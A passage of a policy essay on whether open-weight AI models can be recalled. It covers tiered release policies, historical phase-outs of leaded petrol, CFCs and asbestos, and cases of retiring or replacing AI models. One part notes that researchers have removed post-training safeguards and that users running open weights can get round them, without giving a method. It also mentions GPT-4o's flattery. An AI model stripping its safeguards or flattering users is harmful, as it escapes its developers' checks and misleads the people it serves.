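This argument is more convincing for fraud and hacking than for biological weapons. A bank can change its rules within days of a new kind of fraud appearing, but a society may need years to build the hospitals and vaccine factories that a deliberate epidemic would require.

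Irreversibility can also benefit users. The developer of a hosted model can withdraw it from people who depend on it, either to save money or because a government orders it to, as happened with Fable 5. People who have downloaded a model's weights can keep using them. Organisations adopt open models partly to depend less on a few providers, many of them foreign, according to Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026). The volunteers who copied Stable Diffusion 1.5 were protecting a model they used.

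The Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* takes this benefit seriously and opposes an immediate ban, but predicts that open weights will probably not last. In its forecast, criminals use an open model to cause an expensive but survivable disaster, and governments then quickly restrict publication. It acknowledges that a biological attack might be the exception, because attempts are rare and AI is improving fast.

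The main weakness of waiting for a disaster before banning the release of model weights is that the ban would apply only to future releases. The model that caused the disaster would still be on thousands of computers, along with every other model published before the ban. This plan works only if society can live with all of those models permanently.

### Whether old models become harmless

A newer model doesn't make an older one less capable. GPT-2 can still produce exactly the same text as in 2019. Supporters of openness can reply that models become outdated quickly, and few people would choose GPT-2 today because many free models write much better. But GPT-2 is harmless now mainly because it was never very dangerous.

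An old model becomes less dangerous when its targets improve. If it can find only simple software flaws and companies have repaired nearly all of them, an attacker gains little from it, but it remains useful against a hospital that never updates its software. People do not become less vulnerable to toxins over time, so instructions that would help someone make a toxin this year will still work in twenty years.

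Published weights can also be made more capable. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that improvements after release can take a model well beyond what its first safety tests revealed. For example, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from further training, according to Z.ai's download page for *GLM-5.3*. It more than doubled the older model's score on tests of exploiting software flaws. Most users lack Z.ai's expertise and computers, but the example shows that a safety test on release day can badly underestimate what the same base model may later do.

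Old models may even become available to more people. Tse and colleagues note that only well-resourced groups can run and modify the largest open-weight models. As suitable computers become cheaper, more groups will be able to run and modify the same weights.

### How long a closed model keeps a capability scarce

A developer that keeps its weights private can still withdraw its model, but other developers may publish an equally capable one. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on individual skills and on long attacks against simulated networks.

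Results for GLM-5.3 fit the lower end of that range. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026) that it produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, less than five months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. GLM-5.3 was still far behind the newer Mythos 5, scoring 54.4% against 78.0% on the same kind of task, according to Z.ai's own figures.

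Both companies have a reason to make the gap look small. Z.ai wants customers to see its model as a rival to Anthropic's, and Anthropic wants people to take the danger of open weights seriously. AISI sells neither model, so its tests are more useful.

The lag limits what anyone can gain by withdrawing a closed model to keep a dangerous ability scarce:

months of scarcity gained = lag − months before the withdrawal

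| Open-weight lag | Withdrawal after 3 days | Withdrawal after 3 months | Withdrawal after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Almost 4 months | 1 month | None |
| 7 months | Almost 7 months | 4 months | 1 month |

Withdrawing a model quickly can give defenders several months to prepare. But drugs launched after 1960 and later withdrawn for causing harm typically stayed on the market for about ten years. If people took even one year to recognise that a model's ability was dangerous, several open-weight models would probably have the same ability by then. This reasoning does not apply to faults specific to one product, such as GPT-4o's flattery, because rival models may not share them.

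The lag also depends on what open-weight developers publish. If they began to hold back their most capable models, withdrawing a closed model would have more effect.

### Making publication safer without a recall

Several proposals replace the choice between open and closed with tiers, in which a more dangerous model faces stricter conditions. Tse and colleagues divide models into three zones:

- **Green:** the developer may publish the weights, because the risk is acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards.
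- **Yellow:** the developer should release the model in stages or give access only to approved users.
- **Red:** the developer should suspend release. If a model turns out to belong here after publication, only defences elsewhere can help.

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, announced a policy of this kind in December 2026. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) explains that the company will compare each model with its rivals on cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model weaker than the best open-weight rival needs only to pass the safety tests. A company committee must approve publication of any model that matches or beats that rival. If the model also matches the best closed models, DeepSeek must show that the remaining risk is well below its limits. DeepSeek sensibly tests the weights without its server-side filters, because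 downloaders won't have them. However, each time the best open-weight model improves, more capable models will need only to pass the safety tests, and the committee consists mainly of the company's own staff.

Özcan and colleagues suggest letting approved researchers download the riskier models, much as medical databases admit approved users. But the weights can still leak, as LLaMA's did after Meta restricted them to approved researchers. If 500 people receive a file and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 39%. Özcan and colleagues also propose sandboxes, in which researchers work with a model without obtaining its weights. A developer can close a sandbox, so a sandbox is safer for a model the developer may need to withdraw.

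Other researchers try to make the weights themselves less dangerous. Developers can filter hazardous material out of the training data, since users cannot easily recover knowledge that a model never acquired. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences available, but Casper and colleagues are less confident. Filtering has worked best when developers removed a whole scientific field, and less well for narrow topics or general behaviour. One attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. It is also unclear how to filter out offensive hacking without losing the closely related skills that defenders need. A filtered model can also still use dangerous information that someone gives it later.

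Safeguards that developers add after the main training have a poorer record. Researchers have designed some to survive further training, but others have repeatedly removed them. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, warns that users who run an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards. For now, these safeguards may reduce the harm from publication, but developers cannot rely on them in place of a recall.

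### What evidence would settle the dispute

The next time a developer removes an open-weight model, researchers could measure the effect by recording how soon identical copies appear elsewhere, how many people download them, and how many known models derived from it remain available. Hosting sites already have much of this information. If use fell by half and stayed there, deletion would be more useful than the cases of LLaMA and Stable Diffusion suggest.

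To estimate marginal risk, an independent laboratory could randomly assign people to attempt harmless versions of dangerous tasks with an open-weight model, a closed model or ordinary search tools. It should repeat the experiment for each major release and include a group that uses only the tools available in a fixed earlier year. Comparisons with that group would show a gradual increase in risk that comparisons with the latest alternatives would miss.

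Obsolescence can also be tested. Laboratories could take weights published two or three years ago, add the best current software and training methods, and see whether the models score higher. Investigators of real attacks could record which model the attacker used and its publication date. If attackers nearly always use recent models, and old ones fail against current defences, publication does less lasting harm than its critics fear. If old models keep appearing in successful attacks, the harm from a release will continue long after publication.

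These measurements would help most with common crimes such as fraud and hacking, and much less with a rare catastrophe, because there may be no earlier cases to count. For that risk, developers and governments have to decide how much evidence of danger they need before publication, since they cannot recall the weights if more evidence emerges later.

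## Whether an entrenched technology can be phased out

A government can end new supply of a technology and let existing copies wear out, even when nobody can recall them, as with lead paint on people's walls or model weights on strangers' computers. Phase-outs usually begin late, when other products and habits have come to depend on the technology and, as Collingridge warned, control has become expensive and slow. Leaded petrol, asbestos and the refrigerant gases called CFCs were all deeply entrenched, yet governments have ended nearly all new use of leaded petrol and CFCs worldwide, and of asbestos in more than 50 countries. These phase-outs took between 20 and 100 years.

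### How an early lead becomes permanent

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, studied technologies that improve as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns. Makers learn from experience, and users often benefit from having the same thing as everyone else. He published a better-known version of the model in 1989. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, reproduce its table of what two competing technologies are worth to a new customer, which includes these figures:

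| Earlier adopters of the same technology | 0 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of technology A | 10 | 13 | 16 | 20 |
| Value of technology B | 4 | 13 | 22 | 34 |

The first customer chooses A because it is worth 10 to them and B is worth only 4. This makes A slightly more valuable to the second customer, while B is still worth 4, so the second customer chooses A too, and so does everyone after that. Although each customer makes the best choice available at the time, the 101st gets 20 from A and would have got 34 from B if the first hundred people had chosen B.

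With the same figures, a late subsidy costs much more than an early one. Suppose a government pays each new customer just enough to choose B, until B can attract people unaided. If it starts at once, it has to pay 20 people a total of 63. If it starts after 100 people have adopted A, it has to pay 54 people a total of about 435, nearly seven times as much, and the first 100 still have A. The first of those 54 people needs a payment of 16, so an offer of 10 each would attract nobody. Arthur warned that small subsidies will not revive an excluded technology, and that large ones can drive out the dominant one.

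He also considered customers with different tastes who arrive in random order. Suppose half of them value A at two points more than B, the other half value B at two points more than A, and each sale adds half a point to a technology's value. Once A is five sales ahead, everyone chooses it from then on, even people who would have preferred B. Each technology starts with a 50% chance of winning. If the first two customers happen to prefer A, its chance rises to 70%. Someone who knew everybody's tastes could predict that one technology would take the whole market, but not which one.

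### Why markets sometimes escape

In this model, nobody owns the technologies and customers cannot see ahead. Liebowitz and Margolis object that real markets can avoid or escape lock-in. If B will eventually be worth more, its owner can afford to sell it cheaply to the first customers. People who expect a hundred others to follow can choose B from the start, and a large company can switch by itself. In the 1970s the Beta video format had a two-year lead over VHS, but VHS tapes recorded for longer and buyers quickly switched to them.

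Arthur's best-known example of a bad technology that survived is the QWERTY typewriter keyboard, which he called manifestly inefficient. Liebowitz and Margolis found that most of the evidence for the rival Dvorak keyboard came from August Dvorak, who had supervised the US Navy study that favoured it. They accept that people often regret choices that they could not have known were wrong at the time. They count a choice as a failure only if people could have made a better one at a worthwhile cost, and they found no convincing case of this in private markets.

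That reply works well for keyboards and video recorders, whose users suffer from any faults themselves and will pay for something better. It is much weaker when a product harms other people. Few drivers would pay extra for petrol that is safer for children living beside a main road, so a company can't make much money selling it. Liebowitz and Margolis are themselves less confident about choices made outside markets, where nobody may be able to profit from an improvement.

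### Old factories, matching products and organised interests

Arthur's model leaves out several other causes of entrenchment, including money that owners have already spent. Suppose an old factory makes a chemical for £80 a tonne in running costs, while a new factory using a newer process would cost £100 a tonne, £60 for running costs and £40 to pay for the building. The new process is better, because building and running another factory of the old kind would cost £120 a tonne. But the owner has already paid for the old factory, so running it for £80 a tonne is cheaper than replacing it. The owner will keep using it until it needs major repairs or the law requires a change.

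Products designed to work together also make a technology hard to replace. Oil companies made petrol to suit the engines on the road, while carmakers designed engines to run on the petrol on sale. Sellers may also deliberately make their products incompatible with rivals' products. Farrell and Klemperer conclude in *Coordination and Lock-In* that firms probably do this too often, because incompatibility protects companies that already have many customers.

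Finally, the people who profit from a product are easier to organise than the people it harms. Parson notes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and go to particular firms and buyers, while its harms are delayed and spread across the public. He also cites research on fisheries arguing that political pressure leads governments to settle scientific doubts in favour of catching more fish, which is similar to what happened with lead.

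### Leaded petrol

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors discovered that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, a fault in which fuel burns unevenly and wastes power. Oil companies soon began adding it to petrol, although everyone involved knew that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 five workers died and dozens went to hospital after exposure to the additive at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey.

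The makers of leaded gasoline suspended sales in 1925 while a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General investigated. The committee studied 252 people for a few months, found no good grounds for a ban, and recommended that the government continue the research. Congress did not fund the research, so the industry did it. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had described the dilemma of control in 1925, 55 years before Collingridge's book, when he predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public and the government noticed.

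For the next four decades Robert Kehoe was the leading American authority on the subject. He was medical adviser to the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive. Companies with an interest in lead paid for his laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. Kehoe found lead in people who did not work with it, including villagers in rural Mexico, and concluded that some lead in the body was natural and harmless. He put the danger level at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood, whereas American health officials now investigate a child's exposure at 3.5.

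Kehoe's comparison groups were contaminated. The Mexican villagers, for instance, ate from lead-glazed dishes. The geochemist Clair Patterson noticed the problem because stray lead kept spoiling his measurements of the age of the Earth. In 1965 he estimated that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead. He and his colleagues later measured lead in old layers of Greenland ice, which gave them a comparison from before the contamination. By then almost all petrol contained lead, and they could not have found an unexposed population to study instead.

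The phase-out of leaded petrol began because of other pollutants. To meet limits set under the Clean Air Act of 1970, American carmakers fitted most new cars from 1975 with catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases. Lead ruins a converter, so filling stations had to offer unleaded petrol. Complementary products usually protect an old technology, but converters were incompatible with leaded petrol. General Motors had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, so it no longer had a reason to defend the additive.

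Refiners could replace lead by processing petrol differently or blending in other ingredients, at a modest extra cost. The United States tightened its limits on lead in petrol in stages and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78%. Food companies also stopped sealing cans with lead solder in those years, but the reduction of lead in petrol accounted for much of the fall.

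Rich countries had stopped selling leaded petrol by about 2000, but 117 countries still used it less than 20 years before it was phased out, according to Smithsonian Magazine. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) describes a 19-year campaign that finished when Algerian filling stations stopped selling it in July 2021. Innospec, the last large Western maker of the lead additive, had pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying it. So although a phase-out can be easier to enforce when there are few suppliers, those suppliers can also delay it.

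UNEP estimates that the end of leaded petrol will prevent more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. The exact figure is less reliable than the fall in blood lead that researchers measured directly, because UNEP ran the campaign against leaded petrol and the estimate depends on a model of lead's health effects worldwide. Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel, and lead from past exhaust remains in the soil beside busy roads.

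### CFCs and the ozone layer

Midgley also led the team that developed CFCs as refrigerants in the late 1920s. CFCs do not burn and are barely toxic, which made them much safer in a kitchen than the gases they replaced. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronic parts.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where strong sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom can destroy thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that protects life from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss. The United States nevertheless banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, when spray cans accounted for about half of American CFC use. Pumps and other propellants were cheap replacements. But other uses of CFCs kept growing, and by 1986 world production was nearly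 back to its 1974 level.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. Models based on the 1974 hypothesis that CFCs destroy ozone had not predicted such a loss. Some scientists blamed CFCs, while others suggested changes in the Sun or in the movement of air. Diplomats signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had established the cause. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the negotiators had deliberately not relied on the ozone hole because nobody could explain it.

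Research aircraft were flying through the ozone hole from a base in Chile that same month. Measurements from the flights showed that ozone was low where a reactive form of chlorine was high, and the scientists announced their first results two weeks after the signing. Ice clouds in the very cold Antarctic air convert chlorine from harmless compounds into forms that destroy ozone when sunlight returns in spring.

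The 1987 Montreal Protocol originally required rich countries to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s. It also required regular scientific reviews, and governments could easily tighten the limits as the evidence improved. In 1992 they agreed to end production in rich countries by 1996, with a few exceptions. Poorer countries had until 2010 and received money to help them change. Fewer countries might have signed a treaty that demanded a complete ban in 1987.

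DuPont, an American company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It looked for substitutes in the 1970s, stopped around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed in 1986. In 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. The substitutes were more expensive, but DuPont could sell them too. Companies have little reason to develop a substitute until they expect the old product to be phased out, so a government that waits for a good substitute before announcing a phase-out may wait a long time.

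Some of the replacements caused new problems. HCFCs still damage ozone, although less than CFCs, and HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments have since agreed to phase out HCFCs and cut back HFCs. Enforcement also failed for a time. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had been rising since 2012, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. No government had reported the production, so the treaty's official figures did not include it. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

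In their 2022 assessment, the World Meteorological Organization and UNEP expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. If that is right, the Antarctic hole will have lasted about 70 years after rich countries stopped making the gases that caused it.

### Asbestos

Asbestos is a group of minerals with strong, heat-resistant fibres. Builders and manufacturers used it in insulation, cement pipes, roofing, brakes and hundreds of other products. A British government study found in 1930 that about a quarter of the asbestos workers it examined had scarred lungs. Researchers linked asbestos to lung cancer in 1955 and to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, in 1960. American use nevertheless kept rising until 1973.

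In 1989 the EPA ordered a staged ban on almost all products containing asbestos. Two years later a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, overturned most of it. *Asbestos Ban Under Fire* (2025) explains that the agency had not chosen the least burdensome way to control the risk, which the law then required. The court also wanted better evidence that substitutes would be safe, and it objected to the expected cost. By the EPA's own figures, banning asbestos pipe would have saved three lives over 13 years, at $43 million to $76 million each. The scientific case that asbestos causes cancer was much stronger than the case against CFCs in 1987, so knowing about a harm does not ensure a phase-out.

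American asbestos use fell anyway, and by 1990 it was down more than 90% from its peak, mostly because of lawsuits, workplace rules and customers who wanted other materials. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) traces the modern lawsuits to a 1973 ruling in favour of an insulation worker. The same court later overturned the ban.

Congress changed the law in 2016, and in March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos the country still imported. By then consumption was less than 0.1% of its peak, according to EPA's *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024). Eight plants, owned by three companies, still used raw asbestos as a filter in making chlorine. The plants were between 42 and 83 years old and accounted for about a third of the industry's capacity.

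The EPA stopped asbestos imports by chlorine producers at once but gave them time to convert their plants. According to the EPA's *Biden-Harris Administration finalizes ban on ongoing uses of asbestos* (2024), most conversions must be finished within five years. A company installing a more complicated replacement has five years for its first plant, eight for its second and 12 for its third. The agency did not want to interrupt the supply of chlorine for drinking water, even though two thirds of American chlorine already came from plants without asbestos. A nuclear site in South Carolina may use asbestos gaskets until the end of 2037.

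Converting the eight plants should cost between $2.8 billion and $3.4 billion. The EPA expected the owners to do most of this eventually without a ban, and expected the conversions to save energy, so it estimated the extra cost of the rule at no more than $43 million a year, and possibly nothing. It valued preventing the cancer cases it could count at only about $6,000 a year. That figure omits several uses and diseases, but it shows how little asbestos remained in new products. The agency links asbestos to more than 40,000 American deaths a year, nearly all of which must come from older exposure.

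The rule's survival was uncertain for two years. In June 2025 the EPA told the Fifth Circuit that it wanted to reconsider the ban, which could have taken two and a half years according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025), but it dropped the plan within weeks. Chemical companies had challenged the rule as too strict, and unions and health groups had challenged it as too weak. On 19 November 2026 the court dismissed all of these challenges, holding in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) that none of the challengers had properly shown that the rule harmed them.

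The ban is therefore in force, but the judges did not decide whether the EPA had acted lawfully. National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* notes that another panel of the same court, including one judge who heard the asbestos case, recently struck down a similar rule on the solvent methylene chloride.

None of this affects the asbestos already in buildings. Safety rules cover people who remove or dispose of it, but owners can generally leave it in place if it is in good condition. Demolition crews, electricians and plumbers will be disturbing it for decades.

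### What made a phase-out possible

| | Leaded petrol | CFCs | Asbestos in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 1924–25 | 1974 | 1930 or before |
| First broad restriction | 1970s | 1987 | 1989, mostly overturned in 1991 |
| End of new use | 2021, for cars worldwide | 1996 in rich countries, 2010 elsewhere, with exceptions | Deadlines from 2024 to 2037 |
| Knowledge at the time of action | Lead known to be poisonous, effects of low doses disputed | Plausible chemistry, ozone hole unexplained | Cancer risk long established |
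| Substitutes | Other ways of refining petrol | Ready for spray cans, developed later for other uses | Different for each product |
| Producers | A few makers of the additive | A few large chemical companies | Many in 1989, eight plants in 2024 |
| What remained | Aircraft fuel, lead in soil | Gas in the air and in old equipment | Asbestos in buildings |

Having a substitute seems to matter more than having a full explanation of the harm. Governments acted on CFCs before they had one, and the 1989 asbestos ban failed even though the harm had been explained. In all three cases people kept the service they wanted, whether driving, refrigeration or insulation, and only an ingredient changed. Phasing out the car itself would have been much harder.

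Having few producers helps a phase-out most when at least some of them can make money from the replacement. A regulator can inspect a few factories much more easily than millions of users, and both the lead additive and CFCs came from a few companies. But phasing out leaded petrol took far longer than phasing out CFCs. Makers of the additive had nothing as profitable to sell in its place, whereas DuPont could sell other refrigerants.

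A schedule that governments can adjust also helps. The Montreal Protocol began with modest cuts and became stricter. The chrysotile rule gives chlorine plant owners up to 12 years to stop using asbestos, while brake sellers had only six months because alternatives cost about $5 more per brake. The 1989 ban also had stages, but it covered many products, and the EPA had to defend the ban on each one, including some where it would have saved very few lives.

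These conditions fit the three cases, but three cases are too few to show which conditions are essential. The conditions are also easier to recognise afterwards. In 1980, for example, someone could reasonably have said that there was no good substitute for CFCs in refrigerators.

### Exposure after new use ends

A phase-out acts on sales, while the harm often comes from everything people bought before. Suppose a country installs the same amount of a dangerous material every year, each piece lasts 40 years, and it does harm for as long as it is in place. After 40 years or more, the country bans new installations. The pieces already in place have an average of 20 years left, so:

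exposure still to come = exposure per year before the ban × 20 years

If installations last 40 years, then even after a ban on new ones that works perfectly, people will still suffer as much exposure as in the 20 years before it. Each year of delay adds another year's installations, which will also last 40 years.

How long the harm continues depends mainly on how long the product lasts. Drivers burn petrol within weeks of buying it, so the lead in the air fell almost as quickly as sales of leaded petrol. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, survives in the atmosphere for about 100 years on average, so about 60% of any amount released is still there after 50 years. Old refrigerators and foam add more when the gas inside them escapes.

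Diseases that develop slowly lengthen the delay further. Mesothelioma usually appears several decades after someone breathes in asbestos fibres. It killed about 2,500 Americans in 1999 and about 2,600 in 2015, although US asbestos use had peaked in 1973. Lead leaves the blood within months but stays in bones for decades.

Late control was therefore possible, contrary to the bleakest reading of Collingridge's dilemma. But by the time it came, most of the damage from asbestos was unavoidable and two generations had grown up breathing lead. Changing the petrol, the refrigerants and the chlorine plants cost much less than their entrenchment would suggest. The years of delay were a bigger problem than the expense, because they led to a great many deaths.

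### Products that nobody phased out

These three cases are famous because governments tried to remove the product and mostly succeeded, so they provide little evidence of how often an entrenched technology can be removed. Suppose 100 harmful products are entrenched, and governments try to phase out 20 of them and succeed with 15. Someone who studied only the attempts would find a success rate of 75%, but 85 of the products would still be in use.

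Cigarettes have not been phased out, although the evidence by the early 1950s that smoking causes lung cancer was stronger than the evidence against CFCs in 1987. Tobacco still kills more than 7 million people a year. Smokers are attached to the product itself, many governments collect large taxes from it, and for a long time no substitute satisfied most users. Banning a product that people are attached to can fail. The United States prohibited alcohol in 1920, but drinkers still wanted it and thousands of small producers could supply it, and the country repealed the ban in 1933.

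The bias can also run the other way, because some harmful products disappear without a ban when something better comes along, and historians of regulation may never count them. American asbestos use nearly vanished while the ban was out of force, so a list of successful bans would miss most of that decline. The famous cases don't establish that phase-outs usually work, and a product without a phase-out may still disappear.

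### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers could avoid choosing famous cases by starting from an old list of hazards, such as the one the International Agency for Research on Cancer has kept since the early 1970s. They could take every commercial product that the agency had classed as a cause of cancer by 1990, including those that no government tried to remove. For each product, they could record the number of producers, the price of the best substitute and whether existing producers could make that substitute, using only what people knew in 1990. Someone else could then record how much new use and exposure remained 30 years later. If cheap substitutes predicted a successful phase-out and the number of producers did not, governments would know where to concentrate their efforts.

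The phase-out of leaded petrol is a natural experiment, because more than 100 countries stopped using it at different times after 2002. Countries that imported their petrol could change supplier, while countries with old refineries had to rebuild them. If importers stopped much earlier than refining countries with similar incomes, the old refineries were probably the main obstacle. If both groups stopped at about the same time, politics or the price of the fuel may have mattered more. Surveys of lead in children's blood before and after each phase-out would show how quickly exposure fell once sales did.

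The American chlorine plants will test whether an entrenched technology can be phased out as predicted. The EPA expects six of the eight to convert by 2029, at a known cost and without interrupting water treatment, and the owners have to certify their progress. If the plants meet the deadline at about that cost, it will suggest that even an 80-year-old plant is easier to replace than its owners claimed. If they miss it or chlorine runs short, regulators will need to start sooner and allow more time wherever an essential service depends on old equipment.

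## Whether AI is becoming too embedded to remove

The claim that AI is too embedded to remove could refer to one model, one supplier or AI altogether, and the evidence is different for each. Losing one model is often like taking the lead out of petrol, which let drivers keep their cars, because another model can do much the same work. Replacing a supplier takes longer if a customer has built its systems around that supplier's models. Giving up AI altogether would be a much bigger change, because people or older software would have to do the work again, and by then the people may have lost the skill.

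### GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu. Many users protested. Some had built work routines around the older model, and others missed its warmth and felt they had lost a companion. Within about a day Sam Altman promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, and it returned within days. He later admitted that suddenly removing models people relied on for their work had been a mistake.

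In late January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users protested again, but this time the company went ahead. It had said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates users' attachment to the model, because only subscribers could choose it and ChatGPT gave them a newer one by default. In addition, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is several hundred thousand people. Software companies could keep using GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface for the time being.

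A developer can therefore retire a popular model against the wishes of its most devoted users. OpenAI's later removal succeeded where the abrupt one had failed, but the company had also spent the six months in between improving the replacement, so it is hard to tell how much the extra time helped users adjust.

### The Pentagon's replacement of Claude

The US government's break with Anthropic is a harder test, because the military had built Claude into its systems. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave those that relied on it more, such as the Department of Defense, six months to phase it out. The company had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

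Civilian agencies began to comply with the president's order. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, removed Anthropic from its list of approved suppliers, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho. On 26 March a federal judge in California blocked the order, and the agency put Anthropic back. Four weeks was too short to show whether civilian agencies could manage without the company.

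The Pentagon continued under a different law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and that his department then ordered the removal of all Anthropic products within 180 days. Removing them would be difficult because, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*, Anthropic had until shortly before provided the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud.

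Claude was also part of the Maven Smart System, a platform run by the software company Palantir that the Pentagon uses to sort intelligence. Analysts used the platform to go through satellite images and drone footage, and Claude and other language models helped them identify possible targets and write one-page reports. The Pentagon missed its deadline at the end of August. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, which relays BBC reporting, cites people familiar with the matter who said that staff were still using Claude about a week before the department confirmed that it had stopped. It confirmed this in an early October statement, also quoted in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*.

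Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University and a former defence official, told the BBC that Claude's deep integration with Maven had made it hard to remove quickly. She is probably right, but the Pentagon has not explained the delay, and there are other possible reasons. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after the president's order, and Pentagon staff reportedly used Claude to support operations there. The Pentagon may have been reluctant to replace an intelligence tool during a war, as most organisations would be.

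Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said the Pentagon had replaced Anthropic's models with models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Clubic, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). He also said the change had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir sells Maven to the Pentagon, so he has an interest in saying this. In October, 17 former national security officials argued that excluding Anthropic could weaken national security, citing the Pentagon's continued interest in Claude Mythos (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). Nobody has published a comparison of analysts' work before and after the change, which would be much better evidence than either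 claim.

The Pentagon took a little over seven months to replace a supplier that had once been the only one on its classified cloud. Competition among suppliers helped. By 1 May, the Pentagon had agreed to use AI models and services from eight other technology companies in its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho.

The Pentagon did not try to work without AI. Sankar claimed that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. Assuming eight-hour working days, that cuts the work from about 4,000 hours to four. The figures come from a salesman, but if they are roughly right, the Pentagon could change models within months and still find it almost impossible to go back to planning by hand at the same pace.

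### When the supplier's control is the risk

On 27 August the California judge permanently blocked one of the two supply-chain designations, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, so the Pentagon can still exclude Claude. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

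A developer that can update an AI model after release can correct the model's mistakes, but a customer may see that ability as a threat. In the Anthropic case, the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivering it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the appeals court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates to it.

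Sankar concludes that institutions should be able to change models and, where necessary, hold the weights themselves. This would protect the Pentagon from a supplier that wanted to withdraw or alter a model. But a developer who found a dangerous fault could not recall copies held by customers, so reducing dependence on one supplier in this way would also make AI harder for anyone else to withdraw.

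### The Cursor cut-off that never happened

On 28 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a popular tool for writing software with AI, and proposed 12 November as the cutoff date. Elon Musk's company SpaceX had just bought Cursor. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before.

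Cursor's users had several alternatives. Co-founder Michael Truell said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of user traffic, as reported in The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models*. Users could switch to another company's models inside Cursor, and Anthropic promised more computing power for its models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. They could also pay OpenAI directly and connect their own accounts. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* notes that autocomplete and background agents would not have worked with a personal account.

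On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that kept its models in the product, by then renamed Grok Build, and made its advanced Astra models available to more users. The agreement includes stronger protections on how customers may use the models and their outputs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, but the companies have published few details. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports unconfirmed speculation that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public.

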